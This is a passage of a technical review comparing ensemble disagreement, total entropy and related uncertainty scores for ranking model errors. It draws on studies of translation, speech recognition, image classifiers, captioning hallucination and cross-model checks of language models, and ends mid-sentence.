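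The condition can fail if the ensemble members are all overconfident, and their disagreement then separates the overconfident cases from the sound ones. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement* reports such a pattern in language models. Other models disagreed more with wrong answers that had low single-model uncertainty than with right answers. Hofman and colleagues add that a poor ensemble makes the ranking less reliable because the expected losses it implies are wrong. The argument also assumes a single correct output, which is reasonable for speech recognition but often false for translation.

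### Translation and speech recognition

In the founding study for sequence predictors, Malinin and Gales trained ten English–German translators on 4.5 million sentence pairs and ten English–French translators on 40.8 million. The training text came from policy documents, news and the web. Within each group, the translators had the same design and differed only in their random starting weights and the order in which they saw the training data. Both groups translated the same 3,003 English news sentences.

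Malinin and Gales trained an ensemble of six speech recognisers, all in the same way, on 960 hours of audiobooks. They tested it on 2,620 clean audiobook recordings, 2,939 harder ones and 12,643 recordings from meetings. The meetings are unlike the training data, and the ensemble's word error rate on them was 50%.

For each input, the ensemble produced one output by beam search with the per-token average. The table gives each score's prediction rejection ratio (PRR) in percent, with quality measured by sentence-level BLEU or word error rate.

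| Test set | Total entropy | Disagreement | Output log-probability | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audiobooks | 61.2 | 59.0 | 65.9 | 61.0 |
| Harder audiobooks | 68.8 | 67.4 | 71.7 | 64.8 |
| Meetings | 57.2 | 54.2 | 66.8 | 63.5 |
| English–German news | 28.1 | 27.3 | 45.8 | 28.9 |
| English–French news | 25.9 | 29.8 | 39.0 | 32.4 |

Total entropy and disagreement are per-token values averaged over the output, and both use the whole vocabulary at each step. Output log-probability and reverse mutual information use only the probabilities of the tokens that the ensemble produced, and they are also divided by the output's length.

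Total entropy and disagreement can be compared fairly because they use the same distributions at the same steps. Total entropy ranks errors better by 1.4 to 3.0 points on speech and by 0.8 on English–German, but disagreement ranks them better by 3.9 on English–French. Total entropy is disagreement plus average member entropy, so adding that average improved the ranking a little in four tests and made it worse in the fifth. These results come from one ensemble per task and have no confidence intervals, so the smallest gaps might reverse with another ensemble.

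The amount of training data may explain the English–French result. The English–French models were trained on nine times as many sentences as the English–German ones, so their own entropy may reflect the range of acceptable wordings, which are not errors, more than insufficient training. This is only a guess, since the target language differs too.

Malinin and Gales conclude that measures of total uncertainty perform best. The large leads that support this conclusion come from the output log-probability score, which they also count as a measure of total uncertainty. On English–German, this score beats disagreement by 18.5 points and total entropy by 17.7 points. Most of its advantage over disagreement therefore comes from scoring only the tokens the ensemble generated, not the alternatives.

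Reverse mutual information is a fairer comparison for output log-probability, because both scores use only the tokens produced. Output log-probability still does better, by 16.9 points on English–German and 6.6 on English–French. In this comparison, the probability the ensemble assigns to an output is a better guide to its quality than the amount of disagreement among the members.

The advantage of output log-probability over total entropy depends on how confident the models are. On audiobooks, the recognisers usually put nearly all the probability on one token, so there are few alternatives to distort the entropy, and the gap is only 3 to 5 points. The recognisers are less confident on meetings, where the gap grows to 9.6 points, and translation models spread their probability more widely still.

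The choice of mean prediction also affects the results for disagreement. When Malinin and Gales computed the scores from the per-sequence average, which fits the theory for whole outputs, the result for disagreement fell from 27.3% to 15.9% on English–German and from 54.2% to 25.9% on meetings. The result for total entropy hardly changed on English–German and fell from 57.2% to 52.3% on meetings. A poor result for disagreement may therefore depend on which average the researchers used.

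The results for single tokens in speech are similar. The next table gives the area under the precision–recall curve for detecting wrong tokens, in percent. The chance level is the share of tokens that are wrong.

| Test set | Chance | Total entropy | Disagreement | Output log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audiobooks | 3.8 | 34.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Harder audiobooks | 10.2 | 42.4 | 40.9 | 43.3 |
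| Meetings | 41.2 | 71.7 | 71.8 | 74.6 |

Total entropy and ensemble disagreement rank errors about equally well, with total entropy slightly ahead on audiobooks and not ahead on meetings. These results avoid the problems with BLEU and with dividing by length, so they are more reliable evidence about familiar inputs than the translation results.

Malinin and Gales also tested the ensemble on 1,500 medical sentences, which are less familiar to the translation models than news. The ensemble generated these translations with the per-sequence average, but the scores below still use the per-token average.

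| Test set | Total entropy | Disagreement | Output log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German news | 29.9 | 29.1 | 46.6 |
| English–German medical | 31.1 | 37.1 | 45.5 |
| English–French medical | 17.3 | about 35 | 40.1 |

On medical text, disagreement ranks translations by quality better than total entropy does in both languages, and about twice as well on English–French. So even a moderate change of subject can reverse which of the two scores ranks better. Output log-probability still ranks translations better than either.

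### A simulated two-class ensemble

In their simulation, Bernardino and Aparicio had deepfake screening in mind, where reviewers can open only a few of the clips that a detector has labelled real or fake. The simulation shows in detail how a larger ensemble can measure disagreement more precisely and yet gain less from it. Each case has a true label y, which is +1 or −1, and member m returns a raw score

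a_m = yμ + u + ε_m.

Here μ sets how easy the classes are to tell apart, u is ambiguity that all members share, and ε_m is member m's own noise. The logistic function turns each raw score into a probability. Most cases are ordinary. In the other 40%, the noisy cases, ε_m varies more, so the members disagree more.

Averaging the raw scores of M members leaves the shared ambiguity untouched and cancels part of the members' own noise. For a given label, the variance of the average is

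v = s² + τ²/M,

where s is the standard deviation of the shared ambiguity and τ is that of a member's own noise. If the average score is a distance r from zero, the chance that its sign is wrong is 1/(1 + e^(2μr/v)).

The next table applies this formula to one of their settings, with μ = 1, s = 0.5, and τ equal to 0.3 in ordinary cases and 0.9 in noisy ones. Every case in the table has an average score 0.5 away from zero. The last column is the KL divergence between the distributions of the members' spread in noisy and ordinary cases. A higher value means that the two kinds of case are easier to tell apart by their spread.

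| Members | Chance of error, ordinary case | Chance of error, noisy case | Separation by spread (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 12.8% | 5.8 |
| 10 | 2.1% | 4.6% | 26 |
| 50 | 1.8% | 2.3% | 142 |

In an ensemble of three members, noisy cases have a chance of error ten percentage points higher, but the spread of three scores gives only a rough idea of which cases are noisy. With fifty members, the spread identifies noisy cases almost perfectly, but their chance of error is only half a percentage point higher because averaging has removed most of the extra noise that made them risky.

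Bernardino and Aparicio prove that, at any distance r, the difference between the two chances of error is at most

0.23 × (τ₁² − τ₀²) / (M s²),

where τ₁ applies to noisy cases and τ₀ to ordinary ones. The bound is 0.66/M for the setting in the table. They also prove that if the members' own noise is equally large in every case, the average score alone gives the best possible ranking. If the noise differs between cases, greater spread always means a higher chance of error at the same average score, although the increase may be tiny.

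The proofs assume that the ensemble averages raw scores, while the simulations average probabilities, and the two methods can give different labels. For example, raw scores of 3, 3 and −7 have a negative average, but the corresponding probabilities average 0.64, which favours the positive class.

The main simulations cover 40 settings, with 3 to 50 members and own noise up to six times as large in noisy cases as in ordinary ones. Each setting has 200 repetitions of about 15,000 cases, and the ensemble's error rate ranges from 2.3% to 9.7%. When reviewers check the top-ranked 10% of cases, ranking by disagreement alone catches a smaller share of the errors than ranking by total entropy in every setting, by 13 to 65 percentage points.

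The loss is smallest when the noisy cases have the most noise, but it grows as members are added to the ensemble. When the noise is six times as large, the loss rises from 13 points with three members to 57 with fifty. A score that combines the average and the spread using the exact formula for the chance of error improves on total entropy by 3.4 points with three members and by 0.8 with fifty.

Disagreement does badly on its own because it mixes two quantities. When the members differ only slightly, it is approximately

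½ × p̄(1 − p̄) × σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the members' raw scores. A case can score highly because the mean prediction is unsure or because the members' scores are scattered. Take an ordinary case with an average raw score of 0.1 and a noisy one with an average of 1.5, in an ensemble of fifty with typical spreads. By the approximation, disagreement is about 0.01 nats for the ordinary case and 0.07 for the noisy one, so the noisy case goes first in the queue. But the ordinary case has a 31% chance of error, and the noisy case has about one chance in 80,000. With 40% of cases noisy and room for only 10% in the queue, such cases can crowd out the real errors.

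The mean probability in the noisy case is about 0.79, so the simulated ensemble is far less confident than it should be. Total entropy still ranks the ordinary case first, which is enough for a review queue, where only the order matters.

Bernardino and Aparicio repeated the comparison with other levels of difficulty and ambiguity. Disagreement did worse than total entropy by 12 to 66 points, and the gap was smallest where the ensemble was wrong 11% to 15% of the time. At those error rates, a queue of 10% of the inputs cannot hold all the errors, whichever score is used, and this limits how much the results for the two scores can differ.

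These results come from a simulated binary classifier. Unlike a trained sequence model, it makes one decision per case, between two options, and never builds on its own earlier output. The shared ambiguity is also equally large in noisy and ordinary cases, which may not hold in a trained ensemble. The simulation shows how disagreement can become clearer and less useful at the same time, but measuring the loss of usefulness in a translator or recogniser requires tests on real models.

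### Image classifiers

In trained image classifiers, the gap between the two scores is much smaller. In the 2025 version of their comparison of nine uncertainty measures, Schweighofer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks on each of four datasets of small images. They took predictions from the ensemble's mean, one fixed member, or a member picked at random for each image. For each measure, they calculated accuracy on the most certain half of the images, recalculated it as they gradually added the rest, and averaged the results.

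| Who predicts | Random order | Total entropy | Disagreement | Best measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean prediction | 83.02 | 90.23 | 90.07 | 90.30 |
| One fixed member | 79.67 | 88.12 | 88.12 | 88.24 |
| Random member each time | 80.53 | 88.79 | 88.75 | 88.90 |

The figures are percentages, averaged over the four collections and five runs. For the mean prediction, total entropy is 7.2 points better than a random order and 0.16 points better than disagreement. Results for these two measures varied by about 0.05 points between runs, so the difference between them may be real, but few reviewers would notice it. Uncertainty scores on familiar images are strongly correlated, which makes such small gaps likely.

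The best measure depends on which prediction is used. For the mean prediction or that of a random member, it is the average pairwise cross-entropy, which compares every member with every other. For the prediction of one fixed member, it is the average cross-entropy between that member and the whole ensemble. That member's own entropy reaches only 87.50. An ensemble can therefore help find the errors of a single deployed model, even if the ensemble isn't used to make predictions. Total entropy and disagreement perform equally well for this purpose.

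In the 2024 preprint, Schweighofer and colleagues tested two ways of obtaining several predictions with less compute. One makes small random changes to the last layer of a trained network, and the other randomly switches off parts of the network. With both methods, the best measures were cross-entropies that start from the original network's prediction, even when decisions were based on the average prediction. They concluded that no single measure is universal.

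### Language models

There is an intuitive case for using ensemble disagreement to detect errors in language models. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which studies models that answer multiple-choice questions about music recordings, describes questions on which every ensemble member is confident but no two agree. It treats this pattern, which a single model's distribution cannot show, as a strong signal that the model does not know the answer.

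Total entropy also flags questions on which ensemble members confidently disagree. Suppose there are four options, and each of four members gives 97% to a different one and 1% to each of the others. The mean prediction is 25% for every option, total entropy is 1.39 nats and disagreement is 1.22 nats. If every member instead gives 25% to every option, total entropy is still 1.39 nats but disagreement is zero. A calibrated ensemble is wrong 75% of the time in both cases, so both should be near the top of the ranking. Disagreement improves the ranking only if the ensemble is wrong more often when its members confidently conflict than when they are all unsure.

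Ensembles can also make error detection worse. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* compares a single medical vision-language model with an ensemble on questions about chest X-rays. Entropy from one run of the single model had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.751 for the ensemble (paired interval for the difference 0.065 to 0.154). With a target of at most 5% errors, the single model could answer 88.5% of the questions and the ensemble 23.8%.

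The ensemble members in that test disagreed by 0.057 nats on average, so a lack of disagreement does not explain the ensemble's poor result. Random changes to the single model produced only 0.0001 nats of disagreement, too little to alter its ranking much. Because the test compared an ensemble with a single model, it does not show which of the ensemble's own scores ranks its errors better. But a reviewer deciding whether to use several models should first check that their scores rank errors better than the entropy of one model does.

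## Confident errors and unfamiliar inputs

The main argument for using ensemble disagreement is that it can reveal confident errors, which a model's own entropy cannot flag. It reveals such an error when a second model predicts a different token, but not when both models make the same mistake. Unfamiliar inputs are one source of confident errors, including in translation.

### Translators that copy their input

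Malinin and Gales tested their ensemble of ten English–German translation models on French sentences and, separately, on German sentences. When given French, the ensemble tended to copy the words into its output with high confidence instead of translating them into German. When a model is copying, the next token is easy to predict because it is the next token of the source.

They then measured how well each score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. AUROC here is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one, whether or not the outputs are right. The familiar inputs are English news for the translation models and clean audiobook recordings for the speech recognition models. Each score combines all the outputs in the beam and corrects for length. The first two columns show the two estimates of total entropy, one computed from the full distribution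 at each token and the other from the probabilities of the outputs.

| Unfamiliar input | Total entropy, per token | Total entropy, joint-sequence | Disagreement | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Translation* | | | | |
| Transcripts of audiobooks | 0.660 | 0.741 | 0.732 | 0.750 |
| English with tokens shuffled | 0.829 | 0.827 | 0.967 | 0.965 |
| French | 0.271 | 0.217 | 0.652 | 0.796 |
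| German | 0.408 | 0.349 | 0.761 | 0.892 |
| *Speech recognition* | | | | |
| Harder audiobooks | 0.769 | 0.763 | 0.766 | 0.761 |
| Meetings | 0.965 | 0.979 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| French speech | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

On French text, both estimates of total entropy fall far below 0.5, so the ensemble's predictions usually look more certain on French than on English. Reversing the score would not fix this, because shuffled English raises total entropy and a reviewer does not know in advance which kind of unfamiliar input will arrive. Disagreement and reverse mutual information stay above 0.5 in every row.

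Suppose two ensemble members copy a French word, one with a probability of 0.999 and the other with 0.9. Total entropy is 0.200 nats and disagreement is 0.033. At an ordinary step in an English sentence, the members might give one of two good wordings probabilities of 0.60 and 0.62. Total entropy is then 0.669 nats, but disagreement is only 0.0002. Total entropy is higher at the English step because there is a real choice of wording. Disagreement subtracts average member entropy, which removes the effect of that choice. Reverse mutual information for the French word is 0.083 nats, more than twice the disagreement, because it gives more weight to the hundredfold gap between the members' estimates of the chance that copying is wrong. That may be why it does best on French and German.

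Another test confirms that copying is the cause. Malinin and Gales had the ensemble score fixed texts instead of generating its own. When they paired German sources with English texts, which rules out copying, total entropy had an AUROC of 0.983 and disagreement 0.994. Total entropy fell to 0.224 and disagreement to 0.587 when they paired each German source with itself.

Disagreement can also fail. The English–French ensemble was trained without any German, and on German sentences disagreement had an AUROC of 0.389, compared with 0.131 for total entropy. Only reverse mutual information computed from whole outputs was above chance, at 0.678. Malinin and Gales suggest that copying is so strong in an unfamiliar language that it affects measures of disagreement as well. Disagreement reached 0.881 on French, the language this ensemble was trained to translate into.

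How disagreement is measured also matters. Malinin and Gales had each English–German translator translate the French sentences separately, then compared the translations by word overlap, which gave an AUROC of 0.468. Members that copy the same sentence produce nearly the same text, so comparing finished texts misses the remaining differences in their probabilities.

As explained earlier, length correction hides part of the signal on French. Without it, disagreement rises from 0.652 to 0.784 and total entropy from 0.271 to 0.637. Some of that rise may come from length alone, since the French sentences average 32 words and the English ones 27.

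### Why speech recognition is different

In speech recognition, total entropy and disagreement detect unfamiliar inputs about equally well, and total entropy is slightly better on recordings of meetings. Malinin and Gales give several reasons. A recording carries information about the speaker, language, background noise and microphone, while a translator receives only a string of tokens. Recognisers are usually very confident on familiar recordings and less confident when conditions change. A recording also normally has one correct transcript, so little of the total entropy comes from choice of wording, and there is less to subtract when computing disagreement. A recogniser also cannot copy its input, because the input is sound and the output is text.

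Disagreement has the advantage over total entropy when familiar inputs produce a lot of harmless entropy and unfamiliar inputs lead to confident predictions. This is true of translation, but speech recognition meets neither condition.

### Unfamiliar inputs and errors

A detector of unfamiliar inputs does not necessarily detect errors. Medical sentences were less familiar to the translation ensembles than news, but the ensembles translated them no worse by BLEU. The English–German ensemble scored 32.1 on medical text and 30.1 on news, and the English–French ensemble scored 52.7 and 46.5. BLEU scores from different texts are only roughly comparable. Still, a detector that sent every medical sentence to a reviewer would not be selecting the worst translations.

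French sentences are different, because a copied French sentence is almost never a correct German translation. Suppose all the outputs for French inputs are wrong and make up a share w of the errors in a queue of otherwise English inputs. AUROC averages over the wrong outputs, so for the whole queue

AUROC = (1 − w) × AUROC on English errors + w × AUROC on French errors.

If total entropy had an AUROC of 0.70 on the English errors and disagreement had 0.67, disagreement would give the better queue once French inputs caused more than about 7% of the errors. This calculation uses the measured values of 0.271 for total entropy and 0.652 for disagreement on the French errors, and assumes that correct English translations score much like English translations in general. Even a few inputs that trigger confident copying can therefore erase a small lead for total entropy on familiar inputs. However,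 a language-identification program would catch these inputs with less computation than ten translation models.

### Hallucination in captions and table descriptions

Confident errors may also occur on ordinary inputs. In *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, Xiao and Wang (2021) studied hallucination, which they define as text that the input does not support, such as a caption that mentions a table that isn't in the photograph. They trained four captioning architectures on a standard photograph dataset and used ensembles of five models to separate disagreement between members from the members' average entropy.

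Hallucination became more common as predictive entropy rose. For one Transformer model, annotators judged 3% of verbs unsuitable when entropy was at most 0.8, and 44% when it was above 4. The next table gives the correlation between each part of total entropy and whether a predicted object was hallucinated.

| Part of total entropy | Att2In model | BUTD model | FC model | Transformer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
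| Disagreement | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Average member entropy | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

Disagreement correlates with hallucination more strongly than average member entropy does for all four models, although every correlation is weak. Xiao and Wang give no correlation for total entropy, and it can't be calculated from the correlations for its two parts alone. For the Transformer, if the two parts varied equally and independently, total entropy would have a correlation of 0.283, higher than either part. If disagreement varied only a twentieth as much as average member entropy, the correlation would be about 0.14. The second case is probably closer to the truth, because Xiao and Wang had to use much larger weights for disagreement to compensate for its smaller values. Disagreement therefore probably had a stronger correlation with hallucination than total entropy did.

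They did compare all three quantities in a method for reducing hallucination. Their version of beam search subtracts a penalty from the log-probability of each partial output,

score = ln P(y | x) − λu(y | x),

where u is disagreement, average member entropy or total entropy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Penalising disagreement gave the best captions, as judged by similarity to human ones, for a given reduction in hallucination.

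The BUTD model hallucinated 5.5% of the objects in its ordinary captions. Penalizing disagreement between ensemble members reduced this to 4.2%, and 1.5% of the captions became generic sentences such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for". Penalizing the members' average entropy gave a similar rate of 4.1%, but 28.4% of the captions became generic, because generic sentences are easy to predict and so have low entropy.

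The benefit was less clear for descriptions of Wikipedia tables, where Xiao and Wang tested only the penalty on disagreement. The share of descriptions faithful to the table was 79% without the penalty, 84% with a small one and 80% with a larger one. With 100 descriptions per setting, these differences could easily be due to chance. Fluency fell from 92% to 83% and then 73%. Steering an ensemble away from disagreement is a different task from ranking finished outputs, so even the clearer caption results provide little evidence about how well disagreement would pick out outputs for review. Xiao and Wang acknowledge that a very confident model can still hallucinate.

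### A second model reads the answer

The ensembles so far contain copies of one design. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, instead use two language models, usually from different developers. The first model answers a question. The second reads the question and the answer, and the program records the probability that it gives to each token of the answer. If the answer has T tokens, the score is

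surprise = −(1/T) × Σ_t ln p₂(y_t | question, y₁, …, y_{t−1}).

A second model can help catch confident errors by reading the first model's answer and computing the average negative log probability of its tokens. The reported score is the exponential of this average, the perplexity, which gives the same ranking. In one example, the first model confidently but wrongly gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. The second model gives "1942" a low probability, which raises the score. The check takes little compute because the second model doesn't generate any text. The same pass also provides a second score, the average entropy of the second model's predictions along the answer.

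Gorbett and Jana tested seven models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the second model's surprise had a mean AUROC of 0.73 over 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.59 for the first model's entropy. Surprise did better in 12 of the pairs.

The advantage does not hold for every task. The next table gives mean AUROC for pairs in which the second model's accuracy is more than five percentage points higher.

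| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA with a passage | TriviaQA without a passage | GSM8K arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model's entropy | 0.586 | 0.719 | 0.774 | 0.584 |
| First model's semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |
| Second model's surprise | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Second model's entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Whether the two models' answers differ | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |

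On trivia questions, the first model's own entropy ranks errors better on average than the second model's surprise. Gorbett and Jana note that surprise can be high when a correct answer is worded unexpectedly. Semantic entropy, which also needs only the first model, beats surprise on three of the four tasks, but it requires ten extra answers. Having the second model write its own answer and checking whether the two answers match works better than surprise on every task, and much better on arithmetic. However, writing a long solution takes far more computation than reading one.

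### Does the second model simply know more?

Disagreement between two models can expose errors simply because the second model knows more. Gorbett and Jana argue that this does not explain their results on MMLU, where AUROC had almost no correlation with the gap in accuracy between the models (0.12) and the best pair consisted of two 7-billion-parameter models. On trivia questions with a passage, the correlation was 0.63, so a more knowledgeable second model did help.

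The MMLU argument is weaker than it looks. The models in the best pair are the same size, but the first answered 56% of the questions correctly and the second 72%, so they differ in knowledge. The correlation of 0.12 also covers only the 13 pairs with a gap of more than five points. Across all the tasks, five pairs had a smaller gap.

| Task | First model (accuracy) | Second model (accuracy) | First model's entropy | Second model's surprise |
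|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Mistral-7B (56%) | OLMo-7B (56%) | 0.720 | 0.584 |
| MMLU | Qwen-0.5B (42%) | Llama-1B (43%) | 0.588 | 0.580 |
| TriviaQA with a passage | Mistral-7B (64%) | Qwen-7B (65%) | 0.847 | 0.421 |
| TriviaQA with a passage | Qwen-0.5B (41%) | Llama-3-8B (43%) | 0.778 | 0.616 |
| TriviaQA without a passage | Mistral-7B (66%) | Llama-3-8B (67%) | 0.851 | 0.597 |

The first model's entropy has the higher AUROC in all five pairs. This suggests that the second model needs to be better at the task than the first, even if a larger advantage brings no further benefit on MMLU. But five pairs is a small sample, and three of them have Mistral-7B as the first model. Gorbett and Jana did not test second models that were worse than the first.

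If the second model is clearly better, it may be simpler to use its answers. If it is too expensive to answer every question, it can instead read all of the first model's answers and write its own only where its surprise is high.

### Several models of similar size

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* compares models that are closer in ability. It uses five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers, on ten tasks. The method needs only the text of the answers. A separate network measures how similar two answers are in meaning, and the program computes three scores for the model under test:

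- Self-variation is one minus the average similarity among the model's own answers to a question.
- The combined score is one minus the average similarity between the model's answers and those of the whole group.
- Disagreement is the combined score minus self-variation.

For example, if a model's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.40 to the group's answers, self-variation is 0.05 and the combined score is 0.60. Disagreement is the combined score minus self-variation, or 0.55. Unlike the ensemble disagreement defined earlier, this difference can be negative.

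Disagreement between models separated wrong answers from right ones best when self-variation was low, meaning that the model kept giving much the same answer. The separation was clear in the third of answers with the lowest self-variation and in the lowest 5%. It weakened as self-variation rose, because the models then tended to disagree about right answers too. Taking more answers from one model did not replace comparing it with others. On TriviaQA, self-variation from 20 answers had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.84, depending on the model, while the combined score from one answer per model had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93.

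The next table gives AURC averaged over the five models (lower is better). Self-variation uses ten answers from one model, and the other two scores use two answers from each of the five models.

| Task | Self-variation | Disagreement | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-domain questions (AmbigQA) | 0.325 | 0.456 | 0.278 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 0.391 | 0.441 | 0.335 |
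| Multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | 0.304 | 0.257 | 0.206 |
| Search-engine questions (NQ-open) | 0.388 | 0.484 | 0.323 |
| Questions on scientific papers (QASPER) | 0.533 | 0.602 | 0.503 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.254 | 0.343 | 0.208 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.220 | 0.251 | 0.195 |
| German–English translation (WMT16) | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.010 |
| Summaries (XSum) | 0.681 | 0.759 | 0.609 |

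The combined score is best on all ten tasks, but disagreement alone is worse than self-variation on seven. Disagreement is useful for confident answers but ranks the rest poorly. The samples are small, with 100 questions per task. In translation, only 28 of the 500 outputs counted as wrong, so a few errors could change the translation result considerably.

The combined score did better on average, but self-variation had a higher AUROC in 8 of the 50 combinations of model and task. In some of these, the tested model was the best in the group. On summaries, Qwen2.5-7B was right 48% of the time and the others at most 20%. Its self-variation had an AUROC of 0.819, but disagreement had an AUROC of 0.31, far worse than chance, because the weaker models differed most from Qwen when Qwen was right. On arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate model, and disagreement had an AUROC of 0.346 for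 its answers.

These cases supply some of the evidence missing from Gorbett and Jana's tests and show that weaker models can be misleading, though they are not always. On TriviaQA, the combined score still beat self-variation when the tested model had 32 billion parameters and the other models had 7 to 9 billion.

### The single-model baseline

Both 2026 studies compare ensemble disagreement with the uncertainty of a single model, not with the total entropy of the same ensemble. They therefore don't show that disagreement, which is one part of that total, ranks errors better than the total does.

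| Predictions | First model's entropy | Disagreement | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both confident in the same answer | 0.056 | 0 | 0.056 |
| Confident in different answers | 0.056 | 0.637 | 0.693 |
| Both at 50/50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

The first model's entropy is the same in the first two rows, so it cannot show that the other model disagrees. Ensemble disagreement and total entropy both show it. The same is true whenever all the members are confident, because the two scores are then nearly equal and rank such outputs in nearly the same order. Confident errors are therefore a good reason to add models to an ensemble, but when all the members are confident, they are not a reason to prefer disagreement to total entropy.

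In the last two rows, disagreement ranks confident conflict above shared doubt, while total entropy ranks them equally. This difference helps only if confident conflict leads to errors more often than shared doubt, and we cannot tell whether it does from a comparison with the first model's entropy.

The scores in these studies also differ from ensemble disagreement as defined earlier. If both of Gorbett and Jana's models give 50% to each of two answers, they agree perfectly, but the second model's surprise is 0.693 nats. For an answer drawn at random from the first model, the expected surprise is

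H(p₁) + KL(p₁ ‖ p₂),

which is the first model's entropy plus its divergence from the second model. Surprise therefore resembles a total more than a measure of disagreement alone. Their answers are the first model's likeliest ones instead of random draws, so the formula is only a guide.

The closest counterpart to total entropy in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* is the combined score, which adds self-variation to disagreement. It beat disagreement alone on every task. When the study varied the weights of the two parts, the weight on disagreement that gave the highest AUROC was between 0.4 and 0.7 on the nine tasks other than translation (0.5 weights the parts equally). These results are weak evidence that total entropy signals error better than disagreement alone, because the combined score compares texts and is not the entropy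 of a mean prediction.

The missing comparison would be easy to make on multiple-choice questions. One could average the two models' probabilities for the options, compute the total entropy and disagreement of that ensemble, and test how well each predicts the same errors. Free text is harder because models from different developers usually split words into different tokens, so their next-token probabilities cannot be averaged directly. One would have to pool their answers by meaning instead.

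Malinin and Gales computed total entropy and disagreement from the same ensemble. Neither score was consistently better at ranking errors on less familiar inputs. Disagreement did better on medical translations, and total entropy did better on whole transcripts of meetings. Malinin and Gales did not report how well the scores rank errors in a queue that mixes English and French sentences, where confident copying would give disagreement its best chance of outperforming total entropy.

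## When several answers are correct

Entropy works as a warning of error when a question has one right answer, because any probability the model puts on a second answer is on a wrong one. It works less well when several answers are right, because a model that knows them all also spreads its probability among them. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *The Illusion of Certainty* with two questions about diabetes. People with type 1 diabetes lack insulin, so a model that divides its answers among insulin, cortisol and dopamine does not know which hormone is missing. Type 2 diabetes has several treatments, including metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors, so a model that divides its answers among these may know the subject well.

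Tomov and colleagues prove that when several answers are correct, high disagreement need not mean ignorance, even though disagreement subtracts the members' average entropy from the total. In their tests on such questions, disagreement performed close to chance.

### The true distribution of answers

Tomov and colleagues count all answers with the same meaning as one outcome, as semantic entropy does. Let p\*(y) be the true probability of answer y and p(y) the model's. The model's average log loss then splits into two parts:

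−Σ_y p\*(y) ln p(y) = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p).

The entropy of the true distribution, H(p\*), is data uncertainty. The KL divergence measures how far the model falls short of that distribution, and it is zero only if the model gives every answer its true probability. Tomov and colleagues want an uncertainty score to track this divergence.

Suppose the true shares for the three diabetes drugs are 50%, 30% and 20%. A model that predicts exactly these shares has an entropy of 1.03 nats and no shortfall. A model that gives metformin 98% and the other two 1% each has an entropy of 0.11 nats and a shortfall of 1.28. A review queue ranked by entropy would therefore put the perfect prediction ahead of the inaccurate one.

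### Guarantees with one correct answer

When only one answer y\* is correct, H(p\*) is zero and the shortfall is −ln p(y\*). High entropy then forces a large shortfall. If the entropy is at least δ, no answer can have a probability above some limit α, and that includes the correct one, so

KL(p\* ‖ p) ≥ −ln α.

With ten possible answers and an entropy of 1 nat, α is 0.78, so the shortfall is at least 0.24 nats. This lower bound shrinks as the number of possible answers grows, because many unlikely answers can raise entropy while one answer keeps most of the probability. With a thousand possible answers and the same entropy, the bound is only about 0.10 nats.

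Low entropy cannot guarantee a small shortfall, since a model may be confident and wrong. It can only make a small shortfall likely, and only if the model's average loss is low. Let γ be the lowest probability that the top answer can have when entropy is at most δ, and let L be the average loss over all questions. Tomov and colleagues prove that

Pr(shortfall ≤ −ln γ, given entropy ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − L / (−ln(1 − γ) × Pr(entropy ≤ δ)).

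For example, an entropy of at most 0.325 nats means that the top answer has a probability of at least 0.9. If that answer is wrong, the correct one has a probability of at most 0.1, so the loss is at least 2.30 nats. If a model has an average loss of 0.3 nats and 80% of its predictions have such low entropy, at most 16% of those predictions can be wrong, and the rest of them have a shortfall of at most 0.105.

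Disagreement cannot exceed total entropy, so high disagreement implies high total entropy, which forces a shortfall in the mean prediction. The guarantee for high scores therefore also applies to disagreement. Low disagreement is less reassuring because the members may all be uncertain in the same way. Tomov and colleagues argue that this is rare among accurate members, whose own entropy is close to zero when there is one correct answer. Disagreement then nearly equals total entropy, so it adds little to it in the setting where disagreement's guarantee holds.

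### What fails with several correct answers

When several answers may be correct, no score computed from the prediction alone can distinguish a model's ignorance from real variety in the correct answers. Take any prediction p over K answers. If the true distribution equals p, the shortfall is zero. If the only correct answer is the one with the lowest probability under p, that probability is at most 1/K, so the shortfall is at least ln K. Entropy, like any other score computed from p, has the same value in both cases. For example, a model that gives each of three drugs a probability of one third has no shortfall if each is correct a third of the time, but a shortfall of 1.10 nats if only one is ever correct.

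Ensemble members can disagree strongly even when their mean prediction is exactly right. Suppose three members are each certain of a different drug. Their disagreement is 1.10 nats, the maximum for three members. If the three drugs are equally common answers, the mean prediction matches the true distribution exactly. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* lists the same weakness among the limitations of its disagreement score, which may be high because different models give different correct answers.

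The members in this example are badly wrong individually, however, and disagreement does reveal that. For any true distribution,

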